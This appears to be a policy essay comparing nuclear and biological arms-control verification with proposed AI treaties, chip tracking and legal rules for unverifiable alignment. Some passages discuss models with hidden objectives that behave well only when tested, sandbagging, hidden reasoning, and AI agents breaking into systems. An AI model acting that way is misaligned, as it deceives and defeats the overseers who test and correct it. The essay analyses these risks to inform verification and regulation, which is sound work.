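In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) compare two attempts to limit long-range missiles. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks produced SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites. A missile silo is large, doesn't move and takes a long time to build, so each side could count the other's silos from space.

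In SALT I's Interim Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised "not to start construction of additional fixed, land-based" launchers for intercontinental missiles (quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*). Even this simple count led to disputes. The foundation's list of alleged Soviet violations includes some new silos that the Soviet Union said were for launch control.

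The agreement also barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, such as satellites, or using "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I Text*. However, the ban on concealment didn't require changes to existing construction practices, so a country that had always covered its building sites could argue that it was free to continue.

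SALT I limited missile launchers, the part of the arsenal that was easiest to see, but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States was already replacing single-warhead missiles with ones that carried three, each aimed at a different target. Refitting 500 silos this way adds 1,000 warheads, while satellite images still show 500 launchers. Both sides could therefore keep adding warheads without violating the agreement.

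### One test counts for every missile of its type

A satellite can't see how many warheads are on a missile inside a silo. American negotiators still listed this problem as unresolved in 1975, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text*. But a country has to test a new missile in flight before relying on it, and the other side can use radar to count the warheads that separate during the test.

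The negotiators therefore wrote a presumption into *SALT II* (1979). Under the text reproduced by Law Insider, if a country had developed and tested a launcher for missiles with multiple warheads, "all launchers of that type" counted towards the limit on such launchers, except those used for tests and training. If a country had 200 identical launchers of such a type and put single-warhead missiles in 60 of them, all 200 would still count. The other side didn't need to know what was in each silo, and a country that didn't want its single-warhead launchers counted could build them as a visibly different type.

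The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* shows that a further rule closed the gap in SALT I by barring both sides from testing or deploying an existing type of intercontinental missile with more warheads than that type had already carried in tests. The treaty also restricted encryption of the radio data that missiles send back during test flights when this would impede verification.

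SALT II set an overall limit of 2,400 missiles and bombers on each side, falling to 2,250, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States never ratified the treaty but broadly observed it until 1986, when President Reagan abandoned it and cited Soviet violations. One alleged violation was a second new type of intercontinental missile, when the treaty allowed only one. The Soviet Union maintained that it had only modernised an old type, so the two governments disagreed about how to classify a missile that both could see.

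### A ban that depended on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may keep the same bacteria in the same equipment, so an inspector can count every flask and still not know whether the country is complying. A small sample can also grow into a large stock within days.

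The Biological Weapons Convention included no inspections. A country that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 and saw little military use for them, so it accepted a treaty that it couldn't verify.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

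From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations of relevant laboratories, visits and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the visits would be unlikely to catch a determined cheat but could expose the secrets of American biodefence programmes and drug companies. The negotiations then collapsed.

### When inspections are worth the risk

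Coe and Vaynman have a general explanation for failures of this kind. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but what it reveals can also help an enemy attack that country. They call this the transparency-security trade-off, and model each requirement separately. If we leave out the discounting of future gains, a country will keep a deal when

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G - k$$

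where $\lambda$ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and $\tau$ is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. $S$ is the most that the other side can offer as a reward for complying, $G$ is the advantage of being armed over being caught, and $k$ is the cost of arming. The left side is what a cheat expects to lose. It includes successful attempts because the model assumes that nobody can hide a finished weapon.

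Suppose $\lambda$ is 10%, $S$ is 10, $G$ is 60 and $k$ is 1. Cheating is worth 5 to the country, and the expected loss from cheating is $1 + 9\tau$, so monitors must catch at least 44% of attempts to deter it. If satellites can do that, the two sides can make a deal without inspections. If only inspectors can, the deal must also meet the security requirement, and a country will refuse when the visits would reveal too much about its defences.

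A refusal to allow inspections isn't proof of guilt. In the years before the 2003 war, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that guarded him. American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that he was protecting himself from the United States, which was trying to overthrow him and had reportedly used earlier inspections to contact plotters.

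The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. The missiles it covered were small and mobile, so satellites couldn't reliably track them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", which the Soviet Union rejected as spying. American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept it either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit sensitive American factories.

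In the second round of talks, the United States asked for access to only one Soviet production facility. A sensor at the site would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. The Soviet leadership also decided that its military had opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. American officials knew the narrower inspections could miss some violations but thought they would catch enough. A complete ban also made the inspectors' task easier, because finding even one banned missile after the deadline for destroying them would prove a violation.

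START combined inspections with a version of SALT II's presumption. According to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, each missile of a new type counted as carrying the most warheads either side had tested on that type. A missile of a type tested with ten warheads counted as ten even if it was deployed with six. New START replaced this rule with a count of the warheads actually on each missile. Inspectors could check the count by choosing a missile and looking at its warheads, which were covered to hide their design but could still be counted.

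New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Up to ten of these could take place at bases with deployed weapons. If a country had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them, which is a reasonable deterrent. The calculation works because a missile can't detect an inspection and change its warhead count in response.

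### What remains after New START

New START, which expired on 5 February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Its verification system had failed years before it expired. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and that Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

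Satellites and spies can only partly replace inspectors. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, says that American intelligence can tell whether Russia is breaking its promises, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. But in January 2025 American officials could tell Congress only that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Inspectors would have been much better able to settle that question.

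TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026) quotes the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, as saying that Russia will stay within the expired treaty's limits as long as the United States does. President Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, which has refused because its arsenal is much smaller. On 19 November 2026 the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. The Arms Control Association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the declaration useful but "woefully insufficient" and urges the nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate.

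### How far the comparison with AI goes

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the fullest attempt to apply this history to AI. According to Baker, the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. But INF inspections ended in 2001, and American intelligence later found Russia developing a banned cruise missile. Detecting the violation didn't save the treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

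Baker is cautiously optimistic, but only about rules on AI training that uses large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. One of Baker's examples is a rule that developers stop training a model when it reaches a set score on a test of hacking ability. Another is a rule that they use certain safety measures when training models for autonomous weapons. These rules concern a model's capability and its developers' conduct, and neither would require anyone to verify a model's goals, so the report is weak support for a treaty that does.

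The early failures in Baker's history are more relevant to alignment. International nuclear inspectors at first focused on sites governments had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while it was under inspection. Behavioural evaluations have a similar weakness, because a model can behave well in the situations testers examine and badly elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors now also use satellite images and tips from intelligence agencies, but satellite images can't reveal a model's hidden objective.

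*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms controllers rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, while interpretability can't yet provide conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept. Requiring all experts to agree is too strict, since seismologists were still arguing about their data when diplomats began to negotiate. But seismologists could test and improve their methods using explosions of known size, whereas alignment researchers can calibrate theirs only on models with deliberately planted faults.

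Treaties also depend on deterrence. In the example above, monitors who caught 44% of attempts were good enough, because a government that expects to be caught will often decide not to cheat. A hidden objective can arise in training without anyone choosing it, and the threat of detection wouldn't prevent that. It is easier to deter a developer from skipping a test or concealing a result. Tests that miss half of all violations may therefore be adequate against a cautious government but much too weak to clear a particular model for release.

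Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch the Soviet Union destroy a missile, and replacing it would have taken a factory. A model is much easier to copy. One with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 27 minutes. Inspectors could watch a company delete a model without learning whether another copy existed.

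SALT II counted every missile of a type as carrying multiple warheads once one had been tested with them. A similar rule could work for AI models: if one copy of a model breaks into a computer system during a test, a regulator can treat every copy as able to do so, whatever its developer says about its goals. But other countries can observe a missile test, whereas a company can test a model in private. Unlike a missile, a model can also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test.

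Governments could also adopt a counterpart to the ban on interference by forbidding developers to train models to hide their reasoning, as SALT II restricted the encryption of flight data. They would then face the difficulty in SALT I's wording about existing practices. A developer might adopt a design because it improves performance, even though it makes the model's reasoning harder to read, and could truthfully say that it hadn't intended to conceal anything.

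Secrecy would limit inspections of AI at least as much as it limited inspections of missiles. An evaluator who can read a model's weights may be able to steal them, and even Anthropic withholds some design details from the METR team in its offices. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that better monitoring technology can make agreements harder to reach if it also improves espionage. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that reports only whether a country is complying, if both sides trust it. An AI inspectorate could report this way on a chip count or a records check, but it would have no reliable finding to report on alignment.

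Another obstacle, examined in Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), is that states want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. This is easier when inspectors can tell the two apart, but with AI they often can't, because the same weights can help a hospital or a hacker. In that respect, a frontier model resembles the bacteria covered by the Biological Weapons Convention more than it resembles a missile. An accident and a defector exposed a violation of that convention that no inspectors had been sent to look for.

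## Proposed treaties on superintelligence

No government has signed a treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Researchers and campaigners have written most of the proposed treaties, which differ greatly in what they would require someone to verify.

| Proposal | What it asks for | What somebody would have to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months, and shared safety protocols | That models following the protocols are safe |
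| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Beijing, March 2024 | Limits on what AI systems can do and may do | That no model crosses them |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | An international agreement by the end of 2026 | Whatever the agreed limits require |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until scientists agree that development will be safe and the public supports it | Scientific and public opinion |
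| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft agreement, November 2025 | A cap on the computing power used in training | Where AI chips are and what they are doing |

### Lifting a ban once AI is safe

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the pause letter. It asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write safety protocols to ensure that models following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter didn't require companies to meet that standard before ending the pause. It separately asked them to develop powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive", a looser test. No leading company paused training in response.

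The phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" is the standard of proof in criminal trials. Under the letter, "independent outside experts" would apply it instead of a jury, but the letter didn't explain who would choose them or what evidence they should accept. The experts would also have to predict how a model will behave in untested situations, whereas a jury judges past events. Even a high standard may be too low if the worst outcome is human extinction, as many signatories feared. An expert who was 99% sure that a model was safe might have no reasonable doubt in the ordinary sense, but a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives.

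The same institute's Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which governments would not lift before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

A survey could establish whether scientists agree without anyone verifying a model's alignment. But somebody would have to decide which scientists to ask and how many must agree. If 70% of AI researchers thought development would be safe and 10% expected it to kill everyone, a government that wanted to lift the ban could call this a broad consensus, and a more cautious government could disagree. Employees of AI companies know the most about frontier models but have a financial interest in the answer. The statement also doesn't specify what evidence should persuade the scientists,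 so they could agree for poor reasons.

Critics can object that a ban might never end, because scientists won't learn how to control superintelligence without building something close to it. Supporters can reply that researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models, since they can't reliably find those models' hidden objectives. If researchers can't do this in weaker systems, they would have little basis for agreeing that a stronger one will be safe.

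### What "proven safe" could mean

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed "guaranteed safe AI", a research programme that tries to define proven safety precisely. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

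Suppose an AI system decides when to charge a large battery, and a simple program checks the temperature every minute and stops charging at 55°C. In the world model, charging heats the battery by at most 2°C a minute, and the battery cools when charging stops. The specification is that the battery must never exceed 60°C. A battery just below 55°C at one check can't be above 57°C at the next, so the system meets the specification. This proof holds whatever the AI's goals are, because it depends only on the program that can overrule the AI.

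But if a damaged cell heats the battery by 6°C a minute, it can reach almost 61°C before the program reacts. The proof is valid, but it relies on a world model that is wrong. Andrew Dickson made this objection more generally in 2024, arguing that a proof applies to a mathematical description and that nobody can describe the physical world in enough detail to guarantee how an advanced AI system will affect it. Supporters can use more cautious models, for example by assuming that any cell might be damaged. This makes the guarantee more reliable but forces the system to charge the battery more slowly.

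The programme has made the most progress on narrow problems. In 2017, before it began, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that experimental neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions had certain safety properties, but each network had only 300 hidden units. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency later put £59 million into a programme led by Dalrymple, whose intended uses include managing electricity grids. Nobody has produced a comparable guarantee for a frontier model.

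For a general-purpose model, writing the specification is probably a bigger obstacle than proving that the model meets it. An engineer can specify a maximum battery temperature, but nobody has a mathematical definition of harm that covers everything a model might do for millions of users. A treaty could therefore require this kind of proof much more easily for a power station's controls than for a superintelligence.

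### Red lines on behaviour

Other proposals would prohibit particular capabilities or actions. In September 2025, former heads of state, Nobel laureates and other prominent people called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", as the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* reports. Their statement, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, gave examples but left governments to choose the actual limits.

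The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed specific limits in Beijing in 2024. One is that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Testers can try to make a model copy itself, and a developer can keep the weights where the model can't reach them. Another limit forbids systems to "unduly increase" their power and influence. An inspector would struggle to apply it because somebody has to decide how much influence is undue.

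The Beijing statement also has a red line on deception, which says that no AI system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other red lines. A model that crossed this line would, by definition, make its regulators think it was safer than it was, so they would mostly catch clumsy attempts at deception.

Scientists meeting in Shanghai in 2025 called for red lines that take into account both what a system can do and what it tends to do. A treaty with such red lines would involve the same choice as the American superintelligence bill. A ban on dangerous skills would also ban useful coding agents, while a ban on only the tendency to misuse those skills would require somebody to verify alignment.

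Red lines work much better as a trigger for action, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, than as a condition for release. Governments could agree in advance to shut a model down everywhere if it attacked, for example, a hospital's computers, although some of the harm would already have happened.

### MIRI's cap on computing power

MIRI's draft agreement limits how developers make models, so it doesn't have to judge the models themselves. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and monitor those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Leading models were trained with many times more operations than the upper limit, which is a hundredth of California's threshold. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

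An H100 does very roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach $10^{24}$ operations. A hundred such groups working together could do it in 18 days if they lost no time exchanging data. The draft therefore depends on preventing people from secretly linking many small groups.

Developers also keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run of $10^{24}$ operations two years from now would achieve as much as one of $9 \times 10^{24}$ today. MIRI's draft would ban research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors couldn't detect this research by counting chips, so they would have to rely mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

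The cap is a substitute for a direct test of safety. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains why. The report suggests that an ideal agreement might let countries develop AI only after other countries had approved a safety case, but it considers the field's understanding of AI safety too "underdeveloped" to discuss this goal easily, so it uses computing power as a proxy. Aaron Scher of MIRI later helped write the draft agreement.

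### Finding the chips

Inspectors could start locating chips with existing technology by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards rather than search for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and developers can spread training over many sites. A country could evade this tracking by smuggling chips before inspectors register them.

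Future chips could report their location. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its message must have come from within 1,500 kilometres. Several servers can narrow down the location. If a country extracts the key, however, another device can send the replies while the real chip is used elsewhere.

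Inspectors have to enter data centres for the first method but not for the second. The second therefore reveals fewer secrets, but it needs chips with better protection against tampering than current ones may have. Scher and Thiergart hope governments will accept more physical access while engineers develop the technology. Cold War governments often refused this kind of access because they feared spying, so inspections that are technically ready may still be politically impossible.

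### Ruling out a large training run

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are used for. In "compute accounting", the operator of a data centre keeps a register of the work done there, inspectors verify as much of the register as they can, and the operator then shows that the unverified time is too short for a forbidden training run.

A stricter cap on training compute may make AI safer, but it is much harder to verify. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can do about $1.26 \times 10^{26}$ useful operations a year. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations would use 79% of that capacity and be hard to hide. A run of $10^{24}$ would use only 0.8%, or about three days of the data centre's work. If inspectors could account for 95% of the year's capacity, the other 5% would be enough for six such runs.

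Inspectors could check the register by repeating a sample of the declared work in a second data centre and comparing the results. Both countries must trust that data centre not to leak the code, and no such facility exists yet. Inspectors could also infer the type of work from a chip's power consumption, but an operator could disguise one type as another.

Scher and Thiergart think it is more promising to limit how fast data can enter and leave a group of chips. Suppose 128 chips can communicate freely with each other but have an outside connection of only 10 megabits per second. They could send users 100,000 words or word fragments a second, which takes about 3 megabits. But if they were helping to train a trillion-parameter model, sending one full set of updates at two bytes per parameter would take 18.5 days. Engineers could probably build this limit with small changes to existing technology,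 and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. A country might get around it by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often, so inspectors would have to revise the limit as training methods improved.

### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines several kinds of evidence in six layers, each of which could provide some assurance if the others failed. Mauricio Baker also wrote the 2023 study of nuclear verification. The 2025 working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not gone through formal peer review.

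| Layer | How it works | Readiness | How a state might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but others need new chips | Tamper with the chips or their supply |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but still have to develop the analysis | Disguise the data or tamper with the devices |
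| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total work, and secure computers rerun part of it | Needs trusted computers and better analysis | Design false records that survive the rerun |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected programme | Ready now | Use a few loyal people and threaten the rest |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in staff accounts | Mostly ready now | Prepare staff to lie |
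| National intelligence | Spies and electronic surveillance look for violations | In use already | Keep the project secret, or dispute evidence that others can't check |

Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version of a network tap in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people are closest to ready, but their effectiveness is unclear.

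Several imperfect layers can together form a strong system. If each of the six layers had a 40% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, the combined chance would be 95%. But a government that could silence whistleblowers might also be able to prepare staff for interviews and keep out spies. The last three layers would then work more like one, and the combined chance would fall to 87%. Either chance of being caught would probably deter a cautious government.

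The system is designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would do about four times the computation that MIRI's draft allows in one training run. Baker and colleagues' paper therefore supports a treaty on the largest projects much better than it supports MIRI's cap.

### Proving which test a developer ran

Scher and Thiergart also consider how one country could trust another's model evaluations. A secure chip can run an agreed test inside a protected area that neither side can read. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the model, runs the test and signs the result. When the developer releases a model, another secure chip checks that its fingerprint matches the tested model's. The foreign government then knows that the released model passed the test, without having seen the weights.

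Simple versions of this chip-based check should be available soon, but current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. A country that broke the chip's security could forge the test result. It could also test one model and use another, unless inspectors monitored every computer that ran the model. The fingerprint identifying the model would need to cover its instructions and tools as well as its weights, since these also affect how it behaves.

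Even with perfect security, the developer could prove only that it ran a particular test on a particular model. If the test misses many hidden objectives, as even AuditBench's best tool did, the foreign government will still have much of its doubt about a model that passes. Better chips can remove the added fear that the result was forged, but reducing the doubt about hidden objectives requires a better test.

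Both sides must also approve the code that runs in the protected area, but a government that has seen a test can let its developers train a model to pass it. To prevent this, the two sides could approve the general program and keep the questions secret, though a model might still recognise that it was being tested.

Scher and Thiergart's report warns that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify even after engineers solve the security problems. The report by Baker and colleagues points out that confirming a model scored below a threshold on a risk test doesn't show that the threshold addresses the risk. It leaves the choice of effective rules to other research.

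Some of the more ambitious ideas would work only with aligned AI. Two countries might ask an AI system they both trust to inspect each other's models, or build models that refuse to help anyone violate a treaty. Scher and Thiergart think building in such refusals is probably feasible for current models after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for future systems, for much the same reasons that alignment is difficult in general.

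### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it the day it opened, but China has not signed. Signatories are bound only once they ratify it.

The convention aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries must have measures to identify and reduce risks from AI, including testing before first use "where appropriate", and must assess whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. Countries report their progress to a conference of the members, but no international inspectors examine models. The convention excludes national defence and lets countries exempt activities that protect national security. It also excludes systems still in development, unless testing them could interfere with human rights.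 The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so the convention might not cover a similar system.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, have so far agreed mainly to talk. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met in New York on 20 September 2026 for trade talks that included AI, according to Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first AI dialogue under their trade mechanism.

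After a summit in Washington later that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. Neither quoted sentence requires anyone to test a model, and the two are nearly identical, though the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

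An incident channel between the US and China could help if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, similarly wants the two sides to define serious loss of control, set reporting deadlines and decide what happens when someone doesn't report. It also relays a suggestion from Jerry McNerney, who wrote California's SB 813, that California could act first.

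The channel would also be hard to trust, because a government could launch a deliberate attack and claim that an agent had escaped. The victim might ask for the agent's logs, but the other government could refuse, edit them, or not know why the agent acted. Outside investigators had trouble establishing why OpenAI's agents acted as they did, even with the company's cooperation.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.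 An outsider who sees a missile launch can't tell whether an officer considered the decision carefully or just approved the software's recommendation.

Trump also announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. The officials' next round of talks was set for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

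The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Bessent as expecting to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the same outlet that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sharing test methods is much easier than signing such a treaty, because each country can run the other's tests on its own models without revealing its results or trusting the other's.

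## How to write a rule when alignment cannot be verified

Suppose a legislator proposes the clause "No developer shall deploy a model that has hidden objectives." No developer could tell whether it was complying, and a regulator could prove a violation only after somebody had found a hidden objective. The clause would give developers a reason not to search their released models, because any hidden objective they found and reported would be evidence against them. If they never searched, they would have little to fear until a model did something visibly wrong.

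For any proposed AI rule, Guha and colleagues ask whether companies can comply with it and whether compliance would probably reduce the harm at a feasible cost. Companies could comply with all five redrafts below, although the default ban would for now require them to keep their models off the market.

| Approach | Redrafted clause | What an inspector would check | What changes when tests improve |
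|---|---|---|---|
| Observable trigger | No developer shall give a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations unsupervised internet access. If any copy of a model breaks into a computer system, the developer shall suspend every copy within 24 hours. | Computing records, network settings, incident logs | The regulator moves the threshold, or lifts the restriction for models that pass |
| Disclosure | Before deployment, a developer shall publish every test it ran for hidden objectives, all the results, and the limits of each test. | The published results against the original records | The regulator adds the new test to a list that developers must run |
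| Default ban | No developer shall deploy a covered model until the regulator recognises a valid test for hidden objectives and the model passes it. | Whether a recognised test exists, and the model's result | The ban ends for models that pass |
| Liability | A developer shall pay for damage its model causes by acting without authorisation, whatever care the developer took, and shall carry insurance. | The insurance policy | Insurers charge less for models that pass |
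| Safety case | No developer shall deploy a covered model until a competent independent reviewer accepts a written case that it is acceptably safe for its stated use. | The argument, the evidence and the reviewer's reasons | Reviewers expect the new evidence, and developers revise old cases |

### A trigger that somebody can count

Under the first redraft, an inspector doesn't need to know why a model broke into a computer. As in SALT II's counting rule for missiles, one incident counts against every copy of the model. But the rule doesn't protect the first victim, and a developer could train a dangerous model just below the compute threshold and still comply. If the model is harmless, customers lose an agent that could have worked online unattended.

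A legislator could use a measure of capability instead of computing power. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses each of a series of capability limits. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about what comes next as if choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI published, because they come from its internal code. A law would therefore have to specify the text sample and let the regulator run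 the measurement.

Some numerical thresholds are hard to apply before any harm occurs. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). To block a model before a disaster, officials would have to predict these harms, and the prediction may depend on the model's goals.

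A waiting period is easy to check. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. But a model can conceal a goal for 90 days as easily as for 14, so the delay helps only if somebody uses the time to examine the model or prepare for its effects.

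### Disclosure with the limits stated

The disclosure rule goes further than California's SB 53 by requiring developers to report what their tests could have missed. Guha and colleagues warn that a disclosure law may require information nobody can collect. Nobody could compile a complete list of what a test could miss, so the rule should require a number that a developer can measure. For instance, a developer could publish this statement: "We found no hidden objective. The same method finds 58% of planted objectives. We don't know how often it finds objectives that arise in ordinary training."

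A developer could run one weak test, honestly describe its weakness, release a dangerous model, and still comply with the law. A regulator can make this harder by listing tests that every developer must run, but the law still wouldn't stop a release after a bad result.

If the model is harmless, disclosure uses relatively few resources, mostly staff time. But later models could learn published test questions, so developers should give the questions to the regulator in confidence.

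### A ban until somebody recognises a test

The default ban depends on how "valid" is defined. Suppose the regulator tries out each test on models with planted objectives, as suggested for IVOs, and recognises any test that catches at least 90% of those objectives and wrongly flags at most 5% of clean models. If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, passing a test that just meets this standard would lower that chance to about 1.2%.

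The regulator could run this exam. A test that catches all of 29 planted objectives has a true catch rate of at least 90%, with 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that it wrongly flags no more than 5% of clean models, the test would have to clear 59 of them without an error. The exam would therefore need 88 models, which is realistic because AuditBench already has 56 with planted behaviours. The main weakness is that planted objectives may be easier to find than natural ones, so a developer could pass a recognised test with a model that is still unsafe. A developer could also use an unapproved model internally, unless the law defined deployment to include internal use.

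If a model is harmless, the ban deprives the public of the model's benefits until a test exists, and nobody can estimate how long that would take. Developers and their customers therefore have a strong reason to press the regulator to accept a poor test.

The choice of regulator therefore matters. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027. That body could usefully develop tests, but it would be a poor choice to decide when its founders may start selling again. Mowshowitz also reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party has approved OpenAI's guardrails. If the court agreed, a judge would have to decide which third party was competent.

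### Making the developer pay

The fourth redraft imposes strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The developer would decide whether another audit was worth its cost, knowing that it would pay for a mistake, so a court wouldn't need to use the Hand formula to decide this. The clause refers to acts "without authorisation" because victims who had to prove that a hidden objective caused their injury would face the same problem as the auditors.

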